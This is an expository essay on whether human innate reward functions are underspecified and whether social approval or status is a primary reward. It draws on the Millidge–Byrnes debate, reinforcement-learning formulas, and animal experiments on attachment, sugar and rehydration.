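# Human primary rewards: how much they specify, and whether social status is one of them

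## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Primary rewards are the signals that innate brain circuits produce when, for example, a hungry person eats or a cold person gets warm. They affect what a person learns and later wants. Researchers agree that eating, drinking and keeping warm cause primary rewards, but they disagree about whether the good opinion of other people does too, and about how much of what an adult wants can be explained by all the innate rewards together.

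The dispute took its present shape in 2023, in an exchange between two researchers who study the brain partly for clues to building safe artificial intelligence. Beren Millidge, who works across neuroscience and machine learning, had written an essay on where human values come from, in which he called human primary reward functions "extremely underspecified". A reward function is the rule that determines which situations produce a reward signal and how strong it is. Millidge argued that people get very strong rewards and punishments for meeting or failing to meet bodily needs such as food, water and shelter. Once people have met those needs, as those in rich countries normally have, he argued that primary reward becomes rare and doesn't consistently favor any particular behavior. He held that culture then guides what people do, mostly through concepts they absorb with their language.

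Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, partly agreed. He accepted that it is hard to look at a brainstem (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord) and work out what a well-off adult is trying to do, at a given moment or in life generally. But he doubted that such a person runs short of primary reward. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold still cares about social status, and Byrnes put impressing one's friends "in the same category" as eating when hungry, as a primary reward.

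In his answer, Millidge granted that people get primary reward from rising social status even when they are neither hungry nor cold. He also agreed with another commenter that evolution must have built in a drive to seek status alongside the drives for food and shelter. But he disputed the view, which he associated with the economist Robin Hanson, that the status drive directly explains almost everything people do. He argued that people act on complex linguistic values, or at least that those values mediate what the status reward makes them do. People seek status by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive can lead one person to piety and another to buy an expensive car. By "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language shapes and mostly matches, not only words.

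Byrnes accepted the point about "directly" and offered himself as an example. Some mixture of social drives and particular circumstances had led him to think it good to act with integrity, and he now feels some pull towards it even when he is certain that nobody would catch him out. By the end, both men held that status produces primary reward and that this reward affects behaviour through learned concepts. They differed over how much the reward and the concepts each matter, and over which parts of the brain to focus on. Millidge said that perhaps his strongest disagreement was with Byrnes's focus on innate reward circuits, because he thinks most of the values one would want to give an AI form elsewhere in the brain. Neither cited an experiment on status, so their agreement that it is primary is only a shared judgement.

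### Reward, reward function and learned value

Both men describe the brain in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards actions that increased the total. The main difficulty is that a reward may come many steps after the action that led to it, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions were responsible.

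The reward signal strongly affects what such a learner becomes. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), a chapter of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes points out that the same algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward signal and data that programmers supply. He suggests that people and squirrels differ in a similar way. Their learning machinery is vaguely alike, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a human's might reward gaining social status. He notes that the comparison is oversimplified.

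In reinforcement learning as Byrnes applies it to the brain, a reward is a signal inside the learner, rather than a thing such as a biscuit or a medal, as in everyday speech. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he writes that cheese is not a reward, but that eating it will probably cause reward signals at various moments in a hungry mouse's brain. The same cheese has a different effect after a full meal, which is hard to explain if the cheese itself is the reward. Byrnes dislikes the term "primary reward" because many papers use it for objects, calling cheese primary and the tokens a mouse can exchange for cheese secondary. He prefers "innate drives", by which he means circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that cause rewards or punishments. The term "primary reward" does no harm as long as it refers to the signal.

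A reward function covers only what produces a reward signal now, but most of what people pursue produces no such signal at the time. A hungry person will queue outside a bakery they know, even though nobody innately likes queueing, because the queue has acquired a learned value, which is the worth a situation gains when it comes to predict reward. Explicit goals are even further from the innate circuits. Byrnes's example in *Two subsystems* is wanting to get out of debt. No innate circuit contains the concept of debt. The goal arises from innate drives combined with a great deal of learning about money, banks and other people.

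A learned value can feel like an end in itself. Byrnes says he wants both a nap and world peace in this way. But in *Social drives 1* he argues that such desires last only while they track some real and persistent pattern in the reward function, and that the brain otherwise unlearns them. If something a person likes doing turns out to be wholly unpleasant and embarrassing, he remarks, the person may try it once more, but probably not ten times more.

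### How learned value forms

The standard account of how learned values form turns on surprise. At each step the learner compares what it expected with what it got, and uses the difference to correct the expectation. The difference is the reward prediction error, which textbooks write as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left and s′ is the one it has just entered. V(s) and V(s′) are their learned values, and r is the reward signal received between them. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes future reward count for slightly less than present reward. V(s) goes up if δ is positive, which means things have gone better than expected, and down if δ is negative.

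Suppose that a bell rings rarely and unpredictably, that a snack worth a reward of 1 always follows one step later, and that γ is 0.9. The value of the long wait before the bell stays close to 0 because the bell is rare and comes without warning. The value after the snack is also 0 because nothing of interest follows. Only the value of the bell has to be learnt.

| Moment | r + γV(s′) − V(s) | Prediction error δ |
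|---|---|---|
| First bell, before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| First snack, before learning | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Bell, after learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Snack, after learning | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Bell rings but no snack comes, after learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |

At first the bell predicts nothing, so the first snack is a complete surprise. That surprise raises the value of the bell. If each correction moves the value by half of the error, the bell is worth 0.5 after the first snack, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and its value keeps approaching 1, the value of the snack. As the bell's value rises, the surprise shifts from the snack to the earlier bell. If the snacks then stop, the same rule halves the bell's value each time it rings without a snack, from nearly 1 to about 0.5, then 0.25, and so on.

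Two details of the example matter to the dispute about status. After learning, the snack still causes a reward signal of 1 but no longer causes a prediction error, so a brain with small prediction errors may be receiving plenty of reward. The bell, which has no innate appeal, ends up causing an error almost as large as the first snack did. Suppose a scientist could record the prediction error in the brain of someone hearing a compliment. A large positive δ would show that the compliment was good news, but not why. The compliment might trigger a reward signal through some innate circuit, which would make it part of r. Or it might work as the bell does, through V(s′), because the good opinion of friends has so often led to help, company and meals. Both explanations predict the same δ at that moment, so telling them apart requires knowing the person's history of learning or changing it.

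### Where the brain does this

In outline, different parts of the brain do these jobs. The cortex, the folded outer layer, builds a world model, which is the set of learned concepts and expectations the brain uses to represent its surroundings. It builds this model largely by predicting sensory input. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, learn which situations and actions are worth pursuing. The hypothalamus and the brainstem monitor the state of the body and supply innate rewards and punishments. Neurons in two small clusters of the midbrain send the prediction error to the basal ganglia and the front of the cortex by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger.

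The evidence is strongest for dopamine. Montague and colleagues in 1996 and Schultz and colleagues in 1997 linked the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys to the prediction error of reinforcement learning. The neurons respond to an unexpected drop of juice. After training, they respond instead to the cue that precedes the juice, and they briefly fall quiet if the juice doesn't come, roughly as expected from the table. Later studies found a similar correspondence in many species, including rodents and humans. Neuroscientists also widely accept that the basal ganglia take part in learning from reward and that the hypothalamus governs hunger and thirst. They agree much less about the details, including what else dopamine does. Millidge warned that much of his account was speculative and that the underlying physiology was contentious.

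Millidge and Byrnes label their shared picture differently. Millidge calls the basal ganglia "model-free", meaning that they store the results of past experience without simulating the future, while Byrnes calls the whole brain "model-based". They soon traced this to terminology, since Millidge uses "model-based" only for systems that explicitly simulate possible futures and Byrnes uses it more broadly. They differ more substantively over the dopamine regions. Millidge describes these as reward models, and Byrnes asked why he did not simply call them the true rewards. In Millidge's account, they receive input from the cortex as well as from innate sensors, and he thinks the cortex can use this route to attach something very like primary reward to abstract concepts. If Millidge is right, the line between primary reward and learned value is less sharp in the brain than in the formula, where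 r and V are separate terms.

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. In *Two subsystems*, he hypothesizes that these regions learn from scratch, with outputs that are random and useless early in life and gradually become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome lays down its wiring. Byrnes compares its contents to the part of a company's tax software that specifies which form goes with which state. One rule might be to raise goosebumps in the cold. Another, for an undernourished body, would be to produce hunger, begin rewarding the cortex for getting food, slow growth, reduce fertility and dull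 pain. One of the Steering Subsystem's most important tasks is to send the reward signals that steer learning in the rest of the brain.

The argument for the split is that genes cannot specify a connection to neurons whose role depends on what the animal learns. An expanding dark shape overhead often means, to a mouse, that a bird of prey is coming, and mice seem to have an innate circuit that makes them flee at the sight. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such shapes, but which of its neurons end up doing so depends on the life of the individual mouse, so evolution could not have run the innate circuit through the visual cortex. The circuit needs a crude visual detector of its own, and the brainstem has one in the superior colliculus. Byrnes holds that the same goes for taste, smell and the other senses, which is why each of them feeds two separate processing systems.

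This argument is a problem for anyone who thinks status is an innate reward, including Byrnes. Popularity is a concept, and in his scheme concepts belong to the Learning Subsystem. Taste nerves can carry a signal from sugar on the tongue to an innate detector, but no sensory nerve responds specifically to being admired. Byrnes concedes that we have to assume the Steering Subsystem cannot detect abstract things such as grades, debt or popularity until somebody can explain how it would. He believes a specific circuit provides that explanation for approval, and he has proposed one. He also warns against expecting innate circuits to correspond one to one with English words for drives and emotions, so "status" may be a loose label for the effects of several circuits, or for part of what one circuit does.

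The two-part scheme resembles the older, discredited "triune brain" theory of Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan, in which evolution built a reptilian brain first, then added a limbic system on top, and then a neocortex. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers. In his scheme, learning and steering are both ancient, and both have grown more elaborate since. He thinks intelligence depends on the size of the learning part. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the regions he believes learn from scratch, takes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 87 per cent of a human's.

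Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, among others, with similar stories, and does not claim to have invented the division. Some neuroscientists have taken up his version. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in the magazine Asterisk, one researcher praises Byrnes for a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. That researcher had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training targets for different parts of the cortex, so the praise shows interest from someone who already leaned the same way, and the scheme remains a hypothesis. The claim that whole regions such as the amygdala start out as blank learners is bolder than anything in the textbook account of dopamine. Byrnes has not retreated from it. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which announces his revised series, again makes the design of reward functions central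 to the safety of any future AI that learns as the brain does.

### What remains in dispute

The 2023 exchange left three questions open. The broadest is how much innate rewards determine what adults value. Millidge told one commenter that innate reward signals shape adult values significantly, and that their influence is a matter of degree. Byrnes had agreed that nobody could easily work out a person's aims by examining the brainstem. They therefore disagree about how much the reward function leaves undetermined, and about what "underspecified" should mean when genes fix the reward function but not the wants that develop from it.

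The sources also differ on how many innate rewards there are. Millidge's essay names a few bodily needs, while Byrnes in *Social drives 1* thinks there are probably dozens of innate drives, several of them social. If hunger, thirst and cold were nearly the whole list, a comfortable adult would go most of the day with little innate reward or punishment. If the list also included curiosity, play, loneliness and disgust, that person would receive innate signals all day, although the signals might still conflict.

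The last question is whether social approval or social status is a primary reward, and each needs its own answer. Social approval is another person's favourable feeling or judgement about oneself. Social status is one's standing relative to others, which a person can gain through prestige, when others freely give respect, or through dominance, when others are afraid. Millidge and Byrnes discussed mostly status in 2023, but Byrnes rested his case on the example of impressing one's friends, which is at least as much about approval. In his later work he gives approval its own reward, called Approval Reward, and suspects that a separate circuit underlies the drive to feel feared. A bully may have high status in a school where nobody likes him, so evidence that approval is an innate reward would not settle whether status gained through fear is one too.

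## What makes a reward primary, tested on food

By definition, an innate circuit produces a primary reward. Nobody can trace such circuits in a living person, so researchers rely on indirect signs. Food is a good test of these signs because everyone in the dispute over approval accepts that eating when hungry causes primary reward.

The simplest sign that a reward is primary is that it works without prior learning. A baby a few hours old has had no chance to learn that sweetness predicts a full stomach, so if it sucks harder for sugar water than for plain water, learning cannot be the reason. This sign is much harder to use with adults because they have already eaten tens of thousands of meals and seen many smiles.

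A more direct sign that a reward is primary is an innate detector, a genetically specified circuit that triggers a reward signal in response to a particular event, such as sugar on the tongue. Finding one nearly proves that the reward is primary, since "primary" means that the reward has an innate source. But finding one usually requires experiments that researchers can do only on animals.

Persistence may also distinguish primary rewards from learned values. A bell that no longer brings snacks soon loses its appeal, but a primary reward should stay rewarding even when it stops predicting anything else.

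Many bodily rewards also grow stronger with deprivation and weaker with satiety. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal and barely rewarding to one that has just drunk its fill. Pain does not follow this pattern, since nobody builds up a need to avoid burns, yet burns are surely innately punishing. The pattern can therefore be evidence that a reward is primary, but a reward can be primary without it.

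Finally, a primary reward is not a means to another reward. People want money for what it buys, but they want warmth for its own sake. This criterion concerns what the brain has learned, not evolutionary purpose. Sex leads to offspring, but animals that know nothing about reproduction still seek it. Introspection doesn't help much in applying the criterion, because a learned value can feel like an end in itself.

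### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

These criteria owe much to an old argument over whether infants love their mothers only because mothers feed them. The psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, had proposed that animals learn whatever behaviour reduces their drives, meaning the pressures that unmet bodily needs create. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) wrote that most psychologists and sociologists counted hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex as the main primary drives, and thought every other motive, including affection, was derived from these through learning. On this view, a baby comes to love its mother because she so often brings milk. B. F. Skinner explained the appeal of approval in a similar way.

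Harry Harlow, who studied monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, thought that children's affection for their mothers lasted too long to be learned from being fed. Many experiments had shown that a stimulus that gains its appeal from food loses it fairly quickly once the food stops. But children go on loving their mothers for life, long after they stop depending on them for food.

He tested the idea on newborn macaques by giving them two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was a wire mesh frame. Both gave off heat and could hold a feeding bottle, so they differed mainly in how they felt. Eight infants had access to both mothers. Four could get milk only from the cloth mother, and the other four only from the wire mother. An automatic recorder measured how long each infant spent on each mother.

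Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. If affection came from food, the infants fed by the wire mother should have grown attached to her. Instead, they responded to her less as they grew older, although every meal gave them another chance to associate her with milk. Poor nutrition could not explain this, because infants in two further groups, one with only a wire mother and one with only a cloth mother, drank the same amount and gained the same weight.

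The infants showed the same preference when they were afraid. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) described confronting them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them.

Harlow had good reason to reject milk as the main source of the attachment, but he may not have shown that affection itself is primary. The cloth mother was soft, and an infant might find soft contact innately rewarding and learn to value whatever provides it. The attachment would then still be learned, as in the older theory, but through touch instead of milk.

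Some of Harlow's other observations fit this reading. Four infants had lived without any artificial mother until they were 250 days old. When he attached a cloth mother and a wire one to their cages, they screamed, tried to escape and kept as far away as they could for between 12 and 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. The cloth mother evidently didn't appeal to them as a mother at first, though contact with it soon became rewarding. Another infant had spent 180 days with a cloth mother whose head was a plain wooden ball, because it was born before the researchers had made a face. When it later received mothers with painted faces, it turned the faces to the back and eventually took the heads off. Monkeys are unlikely to have an innate preference for a blank ball over a face, so this infant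 must have learned it.

The persistence of an attachment is weaker evidence that it is innate than Harlow's opening argument implied. He separated the first four infants from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months and found little loss of attachment over the next 185 days. But most of the tests let the infants touch the cloth mother again, so they never wholly lost the contact that was supposedly rewarding. Harlow compared the durability of affection to that of learned fears, which also resist extinction. If a learned fear can last for months without renewed pain, a lasting attachment could be learned too.

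His experiment also sets a standard for claims about approval. Showing that people want approval even when it brings no food or money would rule out two sources of learned value, but they could still have learned to value it because it brings other things, such as company, touch or protection.

### Reward as a narrowing gap

Hull's theory had further troubles that had nothing to do with love. Animals often eat before they are short of energy and shiver before they are cold. Money reduces no bodily need, and people still work for it. Food that goes straight into a vein does reduce a need, but animals do not find it rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to save the central idea by joining it to reinforcement learning. They define primary reward as an outcome's estimated power to bring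 the body back towards its ideal state. For each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, there is a set point, and the drive is the distance of the whole body from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the present state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of one regulated quantity and hᵢ* is its set point. The sum runs over all the quantities, and n and m are numbers that shape how fast the drive grows as the body moves away from its ideal. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, the reward is the fall in drive:

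r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4, m = 2 and only one quantity away from its target, the drive is the square of the gap. Suppose a meal always adds 3 units of energy.

| State before the meal | Gap before | Gap after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry | 6 | 3 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Slightly hungry | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Already full | 0 | 3 (too much) | 0 | 9 | −9 |

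The same meal is three times as rewarding to the very hungry animal as to the slightly hungry one, and it is a punishment to the full animal. The formula therefore makes primary reward depend on appetite by definition. It also makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another. If the very hungry animal is equally short of water, also with a gap of 6, the reward from the meal falls from 27 to about 14. Keramati and Gutkin connect this effect with findings such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

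Keramati and Gutkin show that, under this formula, discounting (the slight preference for earlier reward) makes an animal lose reward overall if it starves itself for the sake of the next meal. Letting the gap widen from 0 to 6 gives a reward of −36 and closing it again gives +36, so without discounting the two cancel. If γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step after the fast, its 36 points are worth only 32.4 at the outset, so going hungry loses 3.6. They also prove that, with discounting, maximizing reward is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points over time, with early deviations counting most.

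The link to learning addresses the other two objections to Hull's theory. Money can acquire value by predicting meals, even though it doesn't close any gap itself. The link can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received alcohol each day after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to counteract it when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, an animal learns to start warming itself early because doing so makes the later gap smaller.

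Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives a clear account of hunger and thirst, and later researchers have used it to model salt appetite and long-term eating. It would be too narrow as a general definition of primary reward, because curiosity and play have no obvious set point. For approval to count as primary under this definition, the brain would have to maintain some set level of being liked, as it does with blood sugar.

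Such a level might be learned rather than innate. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that people learn new set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status, and act to reach them as they act to reach bodily set points. They start from what they call the "reward paradox". Nature doesn't award points as a video game does, so an animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. If they are right about learned set points, people could crave recognition when they lack it and lose interest when they have plenty, even without an innate circuit for status.

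A craving that grows with deprivation is weaker evidence of a primary reward than it seems, even for food. Hunger also changes how dopamine neurons respond to food cues, according to the title of *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), and the value of such cues is usually learned. Similar caution applies to research on whether isolation makes people crave company as fasting makes them crave food.

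### Sugar without sweetness

The remaining objection to Hull is that food delivered into a vein reduces a need without rewarding the animal. Keramati and Gutkin address this by starting from the fact that digestion is slow, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. They therefore suggest that the brain uses taste, smell and texture to estimate how much a food will reduce the need, and bases the reward on that estimate. Food that bypasses the mouth doesn't provide these cues, so in their account its reward is zero.

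An older experiment that they discuss points the same way. Two groups of thirsty animals learned to peck at a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow one began to deliver water, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. The second group did not switch, even though each peck gave them the same amount of water. However, the route made no difference to satiety, since animals that got water partly by mouth and partly by tube stopped after the same total. The reward therefore seems to come from the mouth, while the rest of the body determines when the animal stops.

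The reward of sugar does not seem to come only from its taste. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice without a working copy of the gene *Trpm5*, which cells in the tongue need to signal sweetness. The mice still developed a strong preference for sugar solutions, which the researchers attributed to the calories alone. Drinking sugar also released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, as a pleasant taste normally does.

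The mice were probably responding to something more specific than calories, perhaps the way cells use glucose. A review, *Dietary sugars* (2014), cites a later experiment in which mice with the same defect learned to prefer glucose but not fructose when they had a day to choose between bottles, although the two sugars supply about the same energy. The mutation may also not remove taste completely. According to another review, *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (2021), mice without *Trpm5* still show some nerve and behavioural responses to sugar.

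Evidence from the hypothalamus makes leftover taste a less likely explanation. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* (2013) describes an experiment in which sweet-blind mice were offered sugar on one side of the cage and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, on the other. Two groups with an intact hypothalamus later preferred the sugar side, scoring 70 and 79 per cent. A third group, which lacked a particular type of hypothalamic neuron, scored 50 per cent, the same as chance. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant. Still, if an innate detector exists, we would expect to find neurons in the hypothalamus that are needed for sugar to be rewarding, even without sweetness.

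### Water after the drink is over

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, avoided the problem of leftover taste by putting fluids directly into the stomach. They also recorded individual dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain clusters that send the prediction error, while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. About 22 per cent of the neurons became active in time with the licking. Roughly ten minutes after the start, when the bottle was gone and the water was reaching the blood, 39 per cent of the neurons became active in a second wave.

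Several experiments linked the second wave to rehydration. Mice that had never tasted strong salt water would drink it, and their dopamine neurons responded to the licking, but no second wave followed because salt water dehydrates. Plain water delivered through a stomach tube or injected into the abdomen produced the second wave without any drinking, while injected concentrated salt solution suppressed many neurons. The responses varied with the concentration of the blood and were smaller in mice that had not been deprived of water.

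Food produced a similar sequence of responses. When a liquid meal entered the stomach through the tube, 10 per cent of the neurons responded during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards, as the nutrients passed into the blood. A neuron's response during licking did not predict its response later, and neurons that responded to water in the body were not especially likely to respond to nutrients, so each event seems to activate its own set of neurons.

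Grove and colleagues also traced the source of the hydration signal. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus became active after water entered the stomach, and silencing them eliminated the late dopamine response. Activating other neurons, which produce thirst, made mice drink eagerly even when they had had enough. It also increased the dopamine response to water, but had little effect on dopamine by itself. In this case, a hypothalamic circuit signals that the animal has taken in water, and a separate one adjusts the value of the water to the animal's need.

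To find out whether mice learn from the late signal, the researchers gave them two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one flavour sent an equal volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent in salt water. The mice could not tell from the flavour alone which drink would hydrate them. After a few hours of training they strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even in a test where neither drink triggered an infusion. In a later version the mice could drink for only ten minutes, and the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after removing the bottle. These mice learned no preference, while control mice did, which shows that the mice learned what to drink from a signal that came after they had finished drinking.

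This result conflicts with a strict reading of Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which water that the mouth never senses is not rewarding. It conflicts less with the older pecking experiment than it seems to, because the two experiments paired the water with different things. Grove and colleagues mention that others had also failed to make animals work for water delivered through a stomach tube. They reasoned that changes in hydration might teach an animal about flavours better than about actions, since flavour and rehydration go together whenever it drinks. A reward may therefore be primary and still fail a test that pairs it with the wrong kind of action. If approval failed to reinforce pressing a button in a laboratory, that would not show that approval is not innately rewarding.

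What an animal consumes can be equally misleading. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* (2025) reports that blocking the same dopamine neurons prevented mice from learning to prefer a flavour that came with glucose, but the mice still drank as much as before of a nutritious liquid they already knew. An established appetite can evidently continue for a while without the signal that creates new ones.

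### Whether taste is primary or a learned predictor

Grove and colleagues describe the taste of water as a cue that predicts rehydration, much as the sight of water predicts its taste. If the same holds for food, then its taste, the standard example of a primary reward, may be a cue like the bell in the snack experiment, and the real reward may come minutes later in the gut and blood.

The experiments so far only partly support this claim. The mice with stomach tubes learned about flavours that had no special meaning to begin with, so the result shows that rehydration can give value to a taste, but not that every taste gets its value this way. The sweet-blind mice show that sugar can be rewarding even when it doesn't taste sweet, but leave open whether sweetness alone would have been rewarding.

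Saccharin is a better test of that, because it tastes sweet but contains no calories. Animals seek it out, and Keramati and Gutkin explain this as an error in which the taste leads the brain to overestimate how much nutrition is coming. They leave open whether the estimate is learned or evolved, which determines whether the taste is a primary reward. If each animal learned the estimate from nourishing sweet foods, the taste of saccharin has only a learned value. If the estimate evolved because sweet things fed the animal's ancestors, the taste causes primary reward, even though the estimate is a prediction about nutrition and is wrong for saccharin.

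A sweet taste probably has some innate value, which experience then adjusts. Rats that have had plenty of both sugar and saccharin release much less dopamine for saccharin, which suggests that they have learned the difference. In the prediction error, sugar on the tongue would contribute both to r, through an innate detector, and to V(s′), because it predicts what the gut will detect later. The same could be true of a compliment, so evidence that people learn to value praise from particular people would not rule out an innate reward for praise.

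Taste also upsets the tidy connection between reward and need. People go on eating cake when they are full, and drugs that stimulate the brain's reward circuits make animals overeat long after they have met their energy needs. To allow for very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that does not depend on need at all:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If T is 10, the meal that was worth −9 to a full animal is now worth 1, so the animal keeps eating. In their simulations it settles above its set point. The addition is sensible, but it means giving up the definition of primary reward as a reduction of need, at least for foods like cake. Satiety also depends on more than what has reached the stomach. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* (2023) describes brainstem neurons that help suppress appetite and respond when a mouse licks sucralose, but not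 when the sweetener goes directly into its stomach. A sweet taste can apparently reward an animal and start to curb its appetite at the same time.

### The criteria as they apply to signals

In a footnote to *Social drives 1*, Byrnes complains that "primary reward" tends to suggest an object rather than a signal in the brain, and the experiments on food support him. A piece of cheese can cause one signal through the tongue, another through the gut and a third once its nutrients reach the blood. It can also produce learned values, so whether cheese is primary has no single answer.

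Byrnes complicates the requirement of no prior learning. He thinks an innate circuit can detect a large spider in view, but has no direct way to detect one that has gone out of sight. If only the sight were punishing, closing one's eyes would stop the punishment. He therefore proposes that learned predictions feed into the innate circuit, so that believing a spider is near produces a real punishment signal. If he is right, the circuit has to be innate, but the thoughts that trigger it can depend on any amount of learning. Otherwise, praise and anything else people have to understand before they can enjoy it could not cause primary reward.

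With these corrections, the criteria are:

- **No prior learning.** The circuit can produce the signal before the animal has had a chance to learn what the event predicts. Later experience may change how strong the signal is and what sets it off.
- **An innate detector.** Genes specify a circuit that responds to some feature of the event and triggers the signal. This is the strongest evidence of the five.
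- **Persistence.** The event stays rewarding after it stops predicting other rewards. Some learned responses are also slow to fade, so persistence alone is not enough.
- **Deprivation and satiety.** The signal is stronger after a period without the event and weaker after plenty of it. Some innate rewards and punishments lack this pattern, and some learned values have it.
- **Not a means.** The event is rewarding even when the animal has not learned to expect anything further from it. To show this, researchers have to rule out each plausible further reward, as Harlow did with milk.

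## What it means to call human reward underspecified

A reward function can be underspecified in at least four ways. It may be sparse, rarely producing a signal, so that someone who is fed, warm and free of pain would go for hours with hardly any reward or punishment. It may be opaque, so that a scientist who had mapped all of a person's innate circuits still could not tell that the person was trying to become an accountant. (Inferring reward from behaviour is a separate problem.) It may be open in content, fixing what feels good or bad but not which goals a person forms as a result. Or it may depend on internal state and context, as the reward of water depends on thirst.

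A reward function can have some of these properties without the others. Programmers can train a chess program with a reward of 1 for a win and nothing before the game ends. This reward function is about as sparse as one can be and is easy to understand, but nobody could work out from it why the program gave up a bishop. It still constrains how the program plays, because most moves change the chance of winning, and learned value carries the final reward back to earlier positions, as it carried the value of the snack back to the bell.

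The homeostatic formula fully determines reward once the state of the body is known, so dependence on that state is not, strictly speaking, a gap in the specification.

### Millidge's argument for sparse reward

Millidge starts from the strength of bodily rewards, which nobody in the dispute denies. A very hungry person's plans are mostly about food.

His next premise is that people in rich countries meet these needs fairly easily, almost all the time, and that their primary reward then becomes "sparse and uncoordinated", meaning that it comes rarely and doesn't push in any one direction. This is true of hunger and cold, but whether it is true of primary reward in general depends on what else people find innately rewarding.

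From this Millidge infers that reward does not fully determine what the brain learns. If many courses of action bring the same reward, reward cannot select among them, yet the brain must still choose one. The chess program shows that rarity alone does not justify this inference. A comfortable person will eat next month because she goes to work this month, so distant meals could in principle determine what she does all week. His inference also requires that her options differ little in the primary reward they eventually bring. This is plausible for food and shelter, since a graduate choosing between teaching and accountancy will eat well either way.

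He takes the common complaint of ennui as a sign of slack. He thinks human brains work best when pursuing strong rewards with little room for error, and that people feel a lack of meaning when they have too much room. The complaint fits his account, but an innate drive for novelty or company would explain it at least as well. The bored person would then be receiving a punishment signal rather than no signal.

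The last premise concerns how people choose when reward does not determine what they do. Millidge argues that they stop asking what they need to do and ask what they should do, and that they have already learned the answer from their culture. Much of what a child's world model has to predict is what other people will do, praise and condemn, so it comes to include expectations about what someone in a given position ought to do. Habit can also help, because what a person did last time at least did not lead to disaster.

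He thinks people still follow primary rewards as well as social roles, and that the two often conflict. He adds that cultural roles begin to collapse when they become very burdensome or endanger basic necessities. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for that claim because they keep refusing food even when it endangers their lives.

### From expectation to action

A person can know what a good neighbour would do without wanting to do it. An anthropologist, for example, can learn to predict a ritual perfectly and feel no urge to join in. Millidge therefore needs to explain how an expectation could motivate a person, and he proposes two ways.

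One is planning by conditioning, in which a model that has learned what usually goes with what fills in the missing parts of a pattern. Given the opening of a letter and the word "polite", it can produce a polite ending. People steer chatbots this way with prompts, and Millidge thinks the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead most involved in planning, steers the rest of the cortex similarly. Suppose a shop assistant hands a customer too much change. The customer's prefrontal cortex keeps the concept "honest" active. Her world model, built partly from stories and remarks about honest people, fills in that such a person would return the extra money, and her motor areas carry out that plan. She does not list the possible actions, simulate where each one leads, and compare the rewards. Millidge thinks people can simulate the future explicitly, but that they do so slowly and struggle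 to keep track of the steps.

This explains how a value word can produce a plan, but not why the customer plans around "honest" when her world model could just as easily fill in what a crafty person would do. Millidge answers that concepts have a positive or negative valence, which spreads between concepts that often occur together. He explains much propaganda this way, since repeating a slogan alongside words that people already like can make the slogan appealing.

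The charge must have a source, though. Millidge mentions that people usually get a good deal of reinforcement, direct and indirect, for showing the values that those around them want to see. Much of this must consist of praise, blame, warmth and coldness. If these are innately rewarding and punishing, then his account of what settles the values that innate rewards leave open relies on social rewards he left out when he assumed that innate rewards are scarce.

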